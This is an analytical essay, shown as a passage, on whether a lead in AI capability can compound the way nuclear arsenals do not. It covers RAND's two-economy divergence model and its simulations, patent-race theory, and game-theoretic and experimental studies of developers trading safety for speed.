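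The minus sign is realistic for nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, but their arsenals have not helped them build new missiles on time. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule. Arms may even hold back the economy that pays for them. *Arms build‐up and arms race in optimal economic growth*, a 2015 modelling paper, finds that a tight arms race can harm growth.

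Economists had questioned Richardson's model on related grounds before anyone applied it to AI. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) argued that software and electronics give modern weapons production increasing returns to scale. Richardson's model assumes constant or diminishing returns. Under increasing returns, an arms race can have several stable equilibria, and both sides may be better off at one with lower levels of arms. Smith adds that increasing returns strengthen whoever already dominates a technology, which gives weaker rivals a reason to switch to a different technology.

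Increasing returns in missile production come from larger production runs, so a rival that spends as much can get them too, and finished missiles don't help build more missiles. AI may differ because AI systems do some of the research used to develop better ones. If that feedback is strong enough, a rival that matches the leader's spending can still fall further behind.

### How fragile the nuclear balance is

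Wohlstetter wrote his paper to argue that the nuclear balance was not automatic, so it would be a mistake to contrast unstable AI with safely balanced nuclear weapons. He listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. If each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements, about a third of the force succeeds. If the chance is 60 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the force succeeds.

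A measure that makes one hurdle easier to clear can make another harder. Wohlstetter thought missile submarines would survive an attack well but expected them to have serious trouble receiving orders. Small missiles are easy to hide but can carry fewer decoys to get past defences.

The number of weapons a state needs for retaliation can also change. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Good blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and shelters deep in rock might raise it to more than a thousand. If a rival built such shelters, the deterrent of a state that had planned for unsheltered cities would be far too small.

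Secrecy makes such changes hard to foresee. In an optimistic 1956 account of the balance, the physicist Patrick Blackett doubted that America could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later, Wohlstetter pointed out that such a bomb was by then widely known to be possible, which invalidated Blackett's calculations.

Counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons, can still reduce the share of warheads that survives, and missile defence can reduce the share that gets through. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could enable missile defence to stop every missile, though AI might also make nuclear forces easier to protect in some respects. If defences cut the share that gets through from 50 to 10 per cent, as in the last row of the table, the smaller state needs five times as many warheads to get the same number through.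 The size of each arsenal then matters again, and each side has more reason to react to the other.

China seems to be trying to make its nuclear arsenal more likely to survive an attack, as well as larger. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have placed up to 34 warheads with operational forces, breaking with its practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. They think the purpose would be to strengthen China's second strike once it has the early-warning system it is developing. Nuclear rivals can stay balanced with very different numbers of warheads, but they have to work constantly to keep up with new techniques.

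### Whether AI's value levels off

AI's military value might also flatten out, because capability itself reaches a ceiling or because armed forces can use only so much of it. Suppose the military value of capability A is A/(A + 10), which approaches 1 as A rises. A leader at 100 and a follower at 50 then have values of 0.91 and 0.83. Later the leader reaches 1,000 and the follower 100, and the values are 0.99 and 0.91. The ratio of capabilities has gone from 2 to 10, while the ratio of military values has stayed at about 1.09. (The formula is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.)

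As a lead in AI grows, each further gain may add less strategic advantage. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, observes that technical capability rarely translates directly into strategic advantage, and that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail against an opponent trying to defeat them. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues stress that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production. This second point suggests a delay in the leader's advantage more than a limit on it, since a leader that stays ahead for long enough can eventually build what it has designed. Drexler also thinks the asymmetry could grow so large that one side might dominate the other.

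For AI to have an equivalent of the second strike, the follower would need a level of capability that protects it however far the leader advances. Such a level may not exist. Buying more warheads does not make the leader's own cities harder to destroy, but a computer network that is secure against this year's AI may be vulnerable to next year's. The follower may find protection outside AI, in a nuclear arsenal or the ability to sabotage the leader's data centres.

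Nuclear weapons and AI therefore differ in degree in how fragile deterrence is and how far military value levels off as stocks grow. Nuclear deterrence can fail if technology changes enough, and an AI lead can be worth little if extra capability stops being useful. They differ in kind in whether a stock can speed up its own growth, at least if AI does a large part of AI research, because having more warheads doesn't speed up the design of the next one. This also affects what a leader can do with a surplus. Extra research capability could go into finding a hidden submarine, whereas four thousand extra warheads are useless against a submarine that nobody can find.

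## A model of two competing economies

A lead in AI can also grow through the wider economy, as deployment and investment help improve the technology. Tobias Sytsma modelled this in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026). He used a model of two economies, a leader and a follower, to find out when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself.

The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to work beside them. In an appendix, RAND weakens this assumption, which changes the size and timing of the income gap but does not rule out a lasting advantage.

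### Three gaps and the links between them

The model tracks the leader's advantage over the follower in three things:

- x, technology: how much a unit of labour, human or AI, can produce
- z, deployment: how much labour AI adds across the economy
- h, hardware: the compute available to run AI

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means parity, a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10 per cent, and a gap of 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with the research equation, the gaps follow

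ẋ = s_x × x + w × (the smaller of z and h)

ż = ρ × x + s_z × z − τ × (the excess of z over h, if any)

ḣ = μ × y + s_h × h

Here y is the gap in income per head, also measured as a logarithm. Suppose the leader's technology makes labour twice as productive as the follower's, and its AI gives it three times as much labour per head. If investment adjusts quickly, the leader's income per head is six times the follower's. If both still have the same capital per head, the leader's income per head is about 3.5 times the follower's, because capital earns 30 per cent of income in the model.

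| Coefficient | What it measures | Range in the simulations (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| s_x | How fast a technology gap closes (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| s_z | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| s_h | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| w | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
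| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With a coefficient of −0.14, a gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. For a small lead, s_x corresponds to (p − 1) × g − δ in the earlier parity condition, which is the feedback in research minus diffusion. RAND combines feedback and diffusion in one number, so the simulations cannot vary them separately.

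The leader also gets a temporary head start, which RAND calls a first-mover advantage. It adds a constant to each equation for some months and then fades. Whether the leader gains a decisive economic advantage depends on the coefficients. The lead from even a tiny head start grows if they make parity unstable, while the lead from even a large one shrinks if they make it stable. RAND stresses that a decisive economic advantage concerns resources and does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone. The advantage also may not last, because policies and shocks can change the coefficients.

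### Three ways to diverge

When there is enough hardware, the first two equations form a closed system. The test for stability is then the same as in Richardson's arms race. A disturbance that changes as e^(qt) must satisfy

q² − (s_x + s_z) × q + (s_x × s_z − w × ρ) = 0

Both roots are real. Their sum is s_x + s_z, which mathematicians call the trace of the system, and their product is s_x × s_z − w × ρ, the determinant. Both roots are negative, and a small lead dies out, only if

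s_x + s_z < 0 and s_x × s_z − w × ρ > 0

The rivals diverge most directly when s_x is positive, which means that better technology speeds up further improvement enough to widen the gap faster than diffusion narrows it. RAND calls this an intelligence explosion, although s_x describes the gap between rivals rather than the pace of progress. Since s_z is negative, a positive s_x makes the determinant zero or negative, so parity is not stable even if the trace is negative.

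Parity can also be unstable when s_x is negative. Better technology leads to more deployment, and the experience from deployment improves the technology. If the strength of this loop, w × ρ, exceeds s_x × s_z, the lead grows even though both gaps would close without it. RAND calls this the development flywheel.

The third route opens when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. Technology then improves only through the AI that is actually running, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the loop. With fast capital, parity is stable if

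s_x + s_h + μ < 0 and s_x × (s_h + μ) − w × μ > 0

(The deployment gap must also close on its own, which it always does in RAND's ranges.) The second condition fails if the leader can buy enough hardware with its extra income, and learn enough from running AI on it, to outweigh diffusion. A chip shortage that limits both sides can therefore protect the side with more money.

If the loop between technology and deployment is unstable, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap between leader and follower, because the leader takes longer to build up capital. The technology gap still widens at the same rate.

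### Stable and unstable examples

RAND gives example values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade quickly and the links between technology and deployment are weak. All three s coefficients are −0.25, w is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. With enough hardware, the tests give

trace = −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5

determinant = (−0.25 × −0.25) − (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0575

Parity is stable. The roots are about −0.18 and −0.32, so whatever remains of a lead eventually halves about every four years.

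In the "development flywheel", the s coefficients are −0.2, but w and ρ are both 0.9. The tests now give

trace = −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4

determinant = (−0.2 × −0.2) − (0.9 × 0.9) = −0.77

Parity is unstable because one of the model's two roots, 0.7 and −1.1, is positive. The growing part of the gap doubles about once a year, and because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the rivals, each doubling squares that ratio. A 10 per cent lead in both technology and deployment would become 21 per cent after a year, 46 per cent after two and about twentyfold after five. The leader would run short of hardware well before that. With μ at 0.1, parity stays unstable during the shortage, but the logarithm takes about four and a half years to double.

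The gap that RAND calls stable slowly closes when hardware is short. RAND's s coefficients are −0.15, w is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With enough hardware, the determinant is −0.0575, so parity is unstable. When hardware is short, the determinant is (−0.15 × −0.10) − (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.005, so parity is stable by a narrow margin. The lead then shrinks, eventually halving about every 32 years, so it looks almost permanent in a 20-year simulation.

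### What the simulations found

RAND ran 4,000 20-year simulations, split evenly among eight scenarios that combine a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with fast or slow investment. For each run, it drew the uncertain coefficients independently from ranges in which every value was equally likely. It classed a run as convergent if the coefficients made parity stable, and separately counted the divergent runs in which the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's.

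A gap of that size after 20 years means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

| Head start | Convergent, fast investment | Convergent, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
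| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common, but the share of convergent runs stays at about 20 per cent. This follows from the equations, because a head start changes the rivals' starting points but not the coefficients. The small differences between rows are about what chance would produce with 500 runs per row.

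The rest of the runs, between 16 and 38 per cent depending on the scenario, diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap, and their average income ratio in year 20 is about 1.3. The stability test measures whether a lead is growing or shrinking, but not how fast, so RAND's divergent category includes both near-total economic dominance and a leader that is 30 per cent richer after two decades. It would be misleading to say that 80 per cent of the runs end in dominance.

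Technology was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80 and the development flywheel only 2. Flywheel runs are rare because growing deployment is usually limited by a hardware shortage, and reinvestment then takes over. In a summary of the study, RAND puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

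### Acting after the lead has opened

RAND then tested policies that a follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures against the leader's supply chains and data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. RAND represented each policy as a change in the model's coefficients that lasts until year 20, then reran the simulations that had produced a hundredfold gap.

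| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, technology self-reinforcing | Hundredfold gap avoided, technology not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial fails, it delays the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

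The size of that difference depends partly on how strong RAND assumed denial to be. The strong version of denial lowers s_x by 0.06, while the positive values of s_x in the simulations go up to 0.5. Denial can therefore turn a positive s_x negative only if the value was below 0.06, which covers 12 per cent of the positive range. That is close to the 11.5 per cent success rate, although a run can also avoid the hundredfold gap by diverging more slowly. A policy that lowered s_x by 0.3 would presumably do much better, but the study offers no evidence on how much real restrictions would lower it.

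RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial avoids about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it starts early enough. In the other runs, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points. Force matters a great deal at the fivefold mark, where strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

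Whether parity is stable depends only on the equations' coefficients, so a policy that makes it stable would eventually close a fiftyfold gap as well as a twofold one. Waiting hurts the follower in the simulations because the gap is closer to the hundredfold mark when the policy begins, and takes longer to close. In reality, the follower would also have less money to pay for the policy as it fell further behind. The policies in RAND's model change the coefficients by the same amount however poor the follower is, so the study may understate how much waiting hurts it.

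### What the sampling assumes

The stability conditions follow from the equations without simulations. The percentages also depend on the ranges, most of all on the range for s_x.

About 62 per cent of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive, so about that share of the runs has self-reinforcing technology before any evidence about AI is considered. Parity is unstable in all of these runs, even when hardware is short, because μ is never large enough in these ranges to stop a hardware gap from closing on its own. A separate check, not in the study, applied the stability conditions to random draws from RAND's ranges without simulation. Parity was stable in about 20 per cent of draws when hardware was short and about 5 per cent when it was plentiful. The share of runs that converge therefore depends mostly on the ranges.

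Readers can reweight the results for other beliefs about s_x. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive value, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 per cent) reach a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 do (about 5 per cent). Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that s_x is positive would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time. At a 90 per cent chance, the figure is about 70 per cent. RAND's overall figure of about 50 per cent mostly reflects how often its method picks a positive value of s_x. This calculation leaves the other ranges unchanged and keeps the positive values evenly spread up to 0.5.

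RAND based the range for s_z on the spread of smartphones and the range for s_h on construction times for chip factories and data centres. It had no precedent for w and ρ, so it chose 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out. That choice still affects the results. The average value of w × ρ is 0.25, while s_x × s_z can never exceed 0.108 when both are negative, so with enough hardware, the average loop between technology and deployment is more than twice as strong as the strongest damping the ranges allow.

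The upper limit of s_x has a different weakness. RAND derived it from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who argue that software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware once AI fully automates AI research. The derivation has four steps:

1. Software progress has recently run at about 1.4 a year, measured as a logarithm.
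2. Automation makes it four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year for a leader that alone has automated.
3. Half of the extra progress improves the technology that matters in the model, and a quarter of that remains as a gap after diffusion.
4. The result is about 0.53 a year, which RAND rounds down to 0.5.

The fractions in the third step are assumptions. With the same fractions, RAND's full range of speed-ups, from threefold to sixfold, gives limits between 0.35 and 0.88. A larger problem is that the calculation gives a constant gain of about 0.5 a year, whereas s_x multiplies the existing gap. At s_x = 0.5, a 10 per cent lead gains only about 0.05 a year, but a hundredfold lead gains 2.3 a year. A constant gain therefore belongs with the head-start terms. If diffusion closed the technology gap at 0.15 a year and no other loop operated, a permanent gain of 0.5 a year would make the lead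 level off at about 28-fold.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance that software progress accelerates after full automation at about 60 per cent. This is close to RAND's five-eighths, but the two figures measure different things, because progress can accelerate while diffusion keeps two rivals together. Their model also includes a ceiling on software, which RAND's equations lack.

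### Diffusion across a wide gap

Because the equations are linear, each coefficient stays the same however far apart the rivals are. This is reasonable near parity, where the stability conditions apply, but less so for a hundredfold gap. RAND acknowledges in a note that if diffusion grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would diverge, and those that did would settle at a finite size instead of growing forever. It expects that size to be very large, but this depends on how quickly diffusion strengthens. Suppose s_x is 0.2 at parity and falls as the gap widens, with no other links operating. If it falls by 0.1 for each unit of x, the technology gap settles at 2, or about sevenfold. If it falls by only 0.02, the gap settles at 10, or about 22,000-fold.

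In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap in capability, while in RAND's it closes a fixed share of the gap in the logarithm of capability. Gan's model also caps capability at 1, the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field, so a lead cannot grow without limit.

When the rivals are nearly level, closing a share of the gap in levels is almost the same as closing that share of the gap in logarithms, but the two are very different when the leader is a hundred times ahead. If the follower has 1 unit and the leader has 100, closing a tenth of the level gap each year initially adds 9.9 units a year, almost ten times what the follower has, while closing a tenth of the logarithmic gap initially adds only about 0.46.

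If diffusion in RAND's technology equation depended on the level gap while the feedback stayed linear, parity would still be unstable whenever the feedback was stronger than diffusion. But the technology lead would stop growing at about 3.5-fold if the feedback were twice as strong as diffusion at parity, and at about 14-fold if it were five times as strong. A lasting hundredfold lead would require feedback more than 21 times as strong. The income gap would be limited too, because within RAND's parameter ranges a hardware gap shrinks unless a technology gap sustains it.

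Diffusion may also weaken when the gap is very wide. A follower that far behind may lack the engineers to understand what it copies or the chips to run it, and the lead could then keep growing for longer than it would under Gan's form of diffusion.

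## How the leader and the follower choose their effort

In the growth equations, a fixed constant, k, sets each developer's pace. In practice, k depends largely on how much compute and staff a developer chooses to put into research, and each developer watches the other when deciding. A lead can therefore grow because the follower gives up, or shrink because the follower tries harder. Economists have studied such choices since about 1980 in models of patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets most of the reward.

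### When a small lead makes the follower quit

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, begin with two identical firms that pay a fixed cost for each day of research. A firm's daily chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, so the firm that started first always has the better chance. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both stayed in until the discovery, both would expect a loss. The later entrant then quits at once, however short the head start. The paper calls this ε-preemption, and the argument for it works backwards:

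1. If both firms carry on, the leader is the first to gain enough experience for staying in to pay even against a rival that never quits.
2. From then on the leader will not quit. The follower would still expect a loss, so it must.
3. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower saves its money by leaving at the start.

The follower quits, even though it might get lucky and make the discovery first, because it has no way to become the favourite. If the discovery requires a preliminary invention, the follower may have reason to stay, since with luck it can make that invention first, overtake the leader and perhaps drive it out. Similarly, in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest, hoping that a risky move will bring it level. If the variance of that move shrinks to zero, the slightest lead again decides the contest.

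ε-preemption also needs a race in which two firms cannot both make money. That fits AI only loosely. A company with the second-best model can still sell it, and a state that regards defeat as intolerable will not quit because research is expensive.

### A race with four steps to go

In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms choose how fast to go, so the size of the prize matters. In this example, with invented costs, each firm can stand still at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 3 in each round. It sees its rival's choice only after the round. The leader has three steps left and the follower has four. If both finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

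The follower's only chance is to take two steps while the leader takes one. Each then has two steps left, sprints to the finish, and expects half the prize minus 3. Drawing level costs the follower another 3, so it tries only if the prize is above 12.

Above 12, neither firm can afford to be predictable. If the follower always quit, the leader would save money by taking single steps, and the follower would then do better to sprint. Both therefore randomise, with these probabilities from the paper's equations:

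| Prize | Leader takes one step | Follower sprints | Follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 75% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 43% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |

The follower enters the race once the prize exceeds 12, but raising the prize further makes the follower less likely to draw level, because the leader has more to lose and sprints more often. Fudenberg and colleagues say that a larger prize increases the follower's expected effort. In this example, their equations show that increase only when the prize crosses 12. A follower two or more steps behind quits however large the prize is.

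The follower keeps competing only because the leader cannot see it sprint until the round is over. As rounds get shorter, the follower must be closer behind for competing to be worthwhile. As the length of a round approaches zero, ε-preemption returns, meaning that even an arbitrarily small lead makes the follower drop out.

### Why the leader may try harder

Even if both firms stay in the race, the leader may pull away by working harder. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower in a race where progress depends partly on luck, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

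The leader may spend more than the follower because it can have more at stake. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is ahead, 0 when it is behind and 3 when the two are level. If the follower draws level, the leader loses 7 and the follower gains only 3, so the leader has more reason to spend. If level firms earned 6 each, the leader would lose 4 and the follower would gain 6. The leader has more at stake whenever the firms' joint profit is higher when one is ahead than when they are level.

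*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) describes a joint-profit effect, in which the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their joint profits minus their joint costs of effort. The effect of costs can outweigh that of profits. In some of the paper's simulations, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader, because the pattern of effort and the way the market evolves reinforce each other.

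Laboratory evidence that the leader works harder is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and that the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest when players were tied, which fits the theory.

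Two level rivals can end their parity by working hard to get ahead. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modelled pairs of firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms innovate to escape competition with each other, while a laggard innovates to catch up. Suppose each level firm succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year and a laggard catches up at a rate of 0.2. The pair then leaves parity at a rate of 0.6 a year and returns at 0.2, so it is level a quarter of the time. If fiercer competition doubles the effort of level firms and leaves the laggard's unchanged, the pair is level only a seventh of the time. Aghion and colleagues assume that a laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step.

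### Lock-in by chance

Small events can also decide a race in which nobody chooses how hard to compete. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur imagined people choosing one after another between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half the other, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Once one technology is far enough ahead, everyone who arrives later chooses it, including those who naturally prefer the other.

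Suppose lock-in happens at a lead of ten adopters. Until then, the lead is a random walk. A technology that is one adopter ahead has a 55 per cent chance of winning, and one that is five ahead has a 75 per cent chance. From a tie, lock-in takes 100 adoptions on average. In the patent race without leapfrogging, by contrast, even the smallest lead decides the race immediately because the follower can foresee the outcome.

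An AI developer may benefit from a similar process if more users make its systems better, as in the deployment loop of RAND's model. Unlike Arthur's technologies, though, a rival developer can respond before lock-in by cutting prices or spending more.

### When racing is dangerous

Models of AI races usually add the possibility of a disaster that harms both sides. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) examines how a lead affects the care developers take. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing.

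In this model, two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Each team chooses a safety level, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the leader chooses s, the follower can just overtake by choosing s − Δ. The follower's expected payoff is then s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it loses, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins safely. Overtaking is better for the follower when s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves an 80 per cent chance. Near-parity is therefore dangerous, and the leader uses its lead to be safer instead of to finish sooner. The model doesn't cover whether a lead grows, because each team chooses only once and capabilities never change.

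A shared danger does not always make a follower hold back. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two players who decide whether to let AI design its own successors. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of 1.5 to each player. If a second project adds no further danger, a player whose rival has started loses 1.5 by refraining and 0.5 by joining, so both end up in the race. If the second project doubles the damage, that player loses 2 by joining, so refraining is better.

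*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that each choose what share of their compute to spend on research. They compete for a prize for arriving first and share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from automated AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, so it falls behind. These figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate how fast real companies would go, because Gan set the sensitivity of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research.

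The leader may wait for the follower. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leader's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

If the risk is low, both firms race and the gap between them stays constant. At higher risk, the leader can instead slow down or pause while the follower catches up at full speed, and then both advance together at the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one such case, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races loses about 1.5 per cent of the value it would get from racing. Even at high risk, the leader keeps racing if safety research is too far behind.

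Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's new capability becomes visible only when it deploys the model, after a lag L. If both firms have been advancing at the safe pace g and one secretly switches to the maximum speed of 1, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can notice. If the safe pace is half the maximum, a six-month lag gives it a lead of three months' work at full speed. The rival then races too, but this only keeps the gap from growing. Unless the risk is high enough to deter cheating by itself, firms keep to the safe pace only if the lag is below a critical length.

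This hidden lead is proportional to the lag and doesn't compound, because a firm's speed in the model doesn't depend on its capability. With a growth exponent above 1, the same head start would make the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keep growing. Secrecy also has a different effect here than in the 1983 patent race model, where it gave the follower a chance to draw level.

### An experiment on falling behind

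Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how pairs of people recruited online react to their position in a race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, but winners risked a setback that wiped out their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

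The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Players who copy each other's last move advance at nearly the same speed, so this habit would tend to preserve any gap between them.

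The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being further ahead made Unsafe less likely, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is that being further ahead made Unsafe more likely.

Some players may also have taken the risky option because they had given up on winning, not because they feared losing. The setback threatened only players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose could safely collect the extra 1.4 units a round. Because every pair faced the same competition, the experiment cannot show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking.

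### Effort in the parity condition

Choices of effort can be added to the earlier condition for parity. Suppose that for each 1 per cent of lead, the leader's k rises by m per cent relative to the follower's. A small lead, measured as a ratio, then grows if

(p − 1 + m) × g > δ

A response in effort therefore works like a change in the growth exponent p. If the leader outspends the follower, m is positive, and a lead can grow even when p is below 1. With p at 0.9 and m at 0.3, the sum p − 1 + m is 0.2, the same as with p at 1.2 and equal effort. If the follower tries harder, m is negative, and at p = 1.2 an m of −0.2 cancels the feedback.

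The patent models suggest that m is positive when the winner takes nearly everything, each side can see the other's progress and the follower has no way to leapfrog. It can be negative when falling behind would do the follower great harm. Suppose the follower in the earlier example, with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, is a state that would lose 20 by being behind instead of earning nothing. It would then gain 23 by drawing level, while the leader would gain 7 by staying ahead. A shared danger can also make m negative by giving the leader a reason to wait. But a follower that already spends all it can on research cannot add effort, however much it fears losing.

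## Whether AI research has increasing returns

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, the ratio of the leader's software level to its rival's can grow by itself only if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1. This means that added research effort must speed up progress (λ) by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it (β).

### Estimates from past progress

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but Jones's equation gives their ratio from two growth rates:

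1. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ × L^λ × A^(−β).
2. More research effort raises that rate and a higher A lowers it. If the rate stays steady for years, the two effects cancel, so λ × (growth of effort) = β × (growth of efficiency).
3. λ/β is therefore the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort.

If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, for example, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

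*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of this kind. By 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the density of computer chips doubling on schedule, so ideas had clearly got harder to find. But density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by only about 7 per cent, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 5 for chips. For the American economy as a whole, the equivalent ratio is about a third. Chip progress did not accelerate explosively, even with a ratio of 5, because denser chips did not increase the number of chip researchers in proportion.

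For software, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods ranging from this simple division to Bayesian statistics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, interpret that work and Eth and Davidson's as showing that software progress does not sustain itself when the number of human researchers is fixed. The open question is what happens when better software adds AI researchers.

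Eth and Davidson divided software progress in several branches of machine learning and computer science by the growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. Davidson and Houlden adjusted such estimates for limits on compute and for AI getting smarter over time. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, but they warn that guesswork and subjective judgement influence their results. Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put substantial probability on a ratio above 1, but rest on weak data and doubtful models.

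### What changes at a ratio of 1

In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if λ is smaller.

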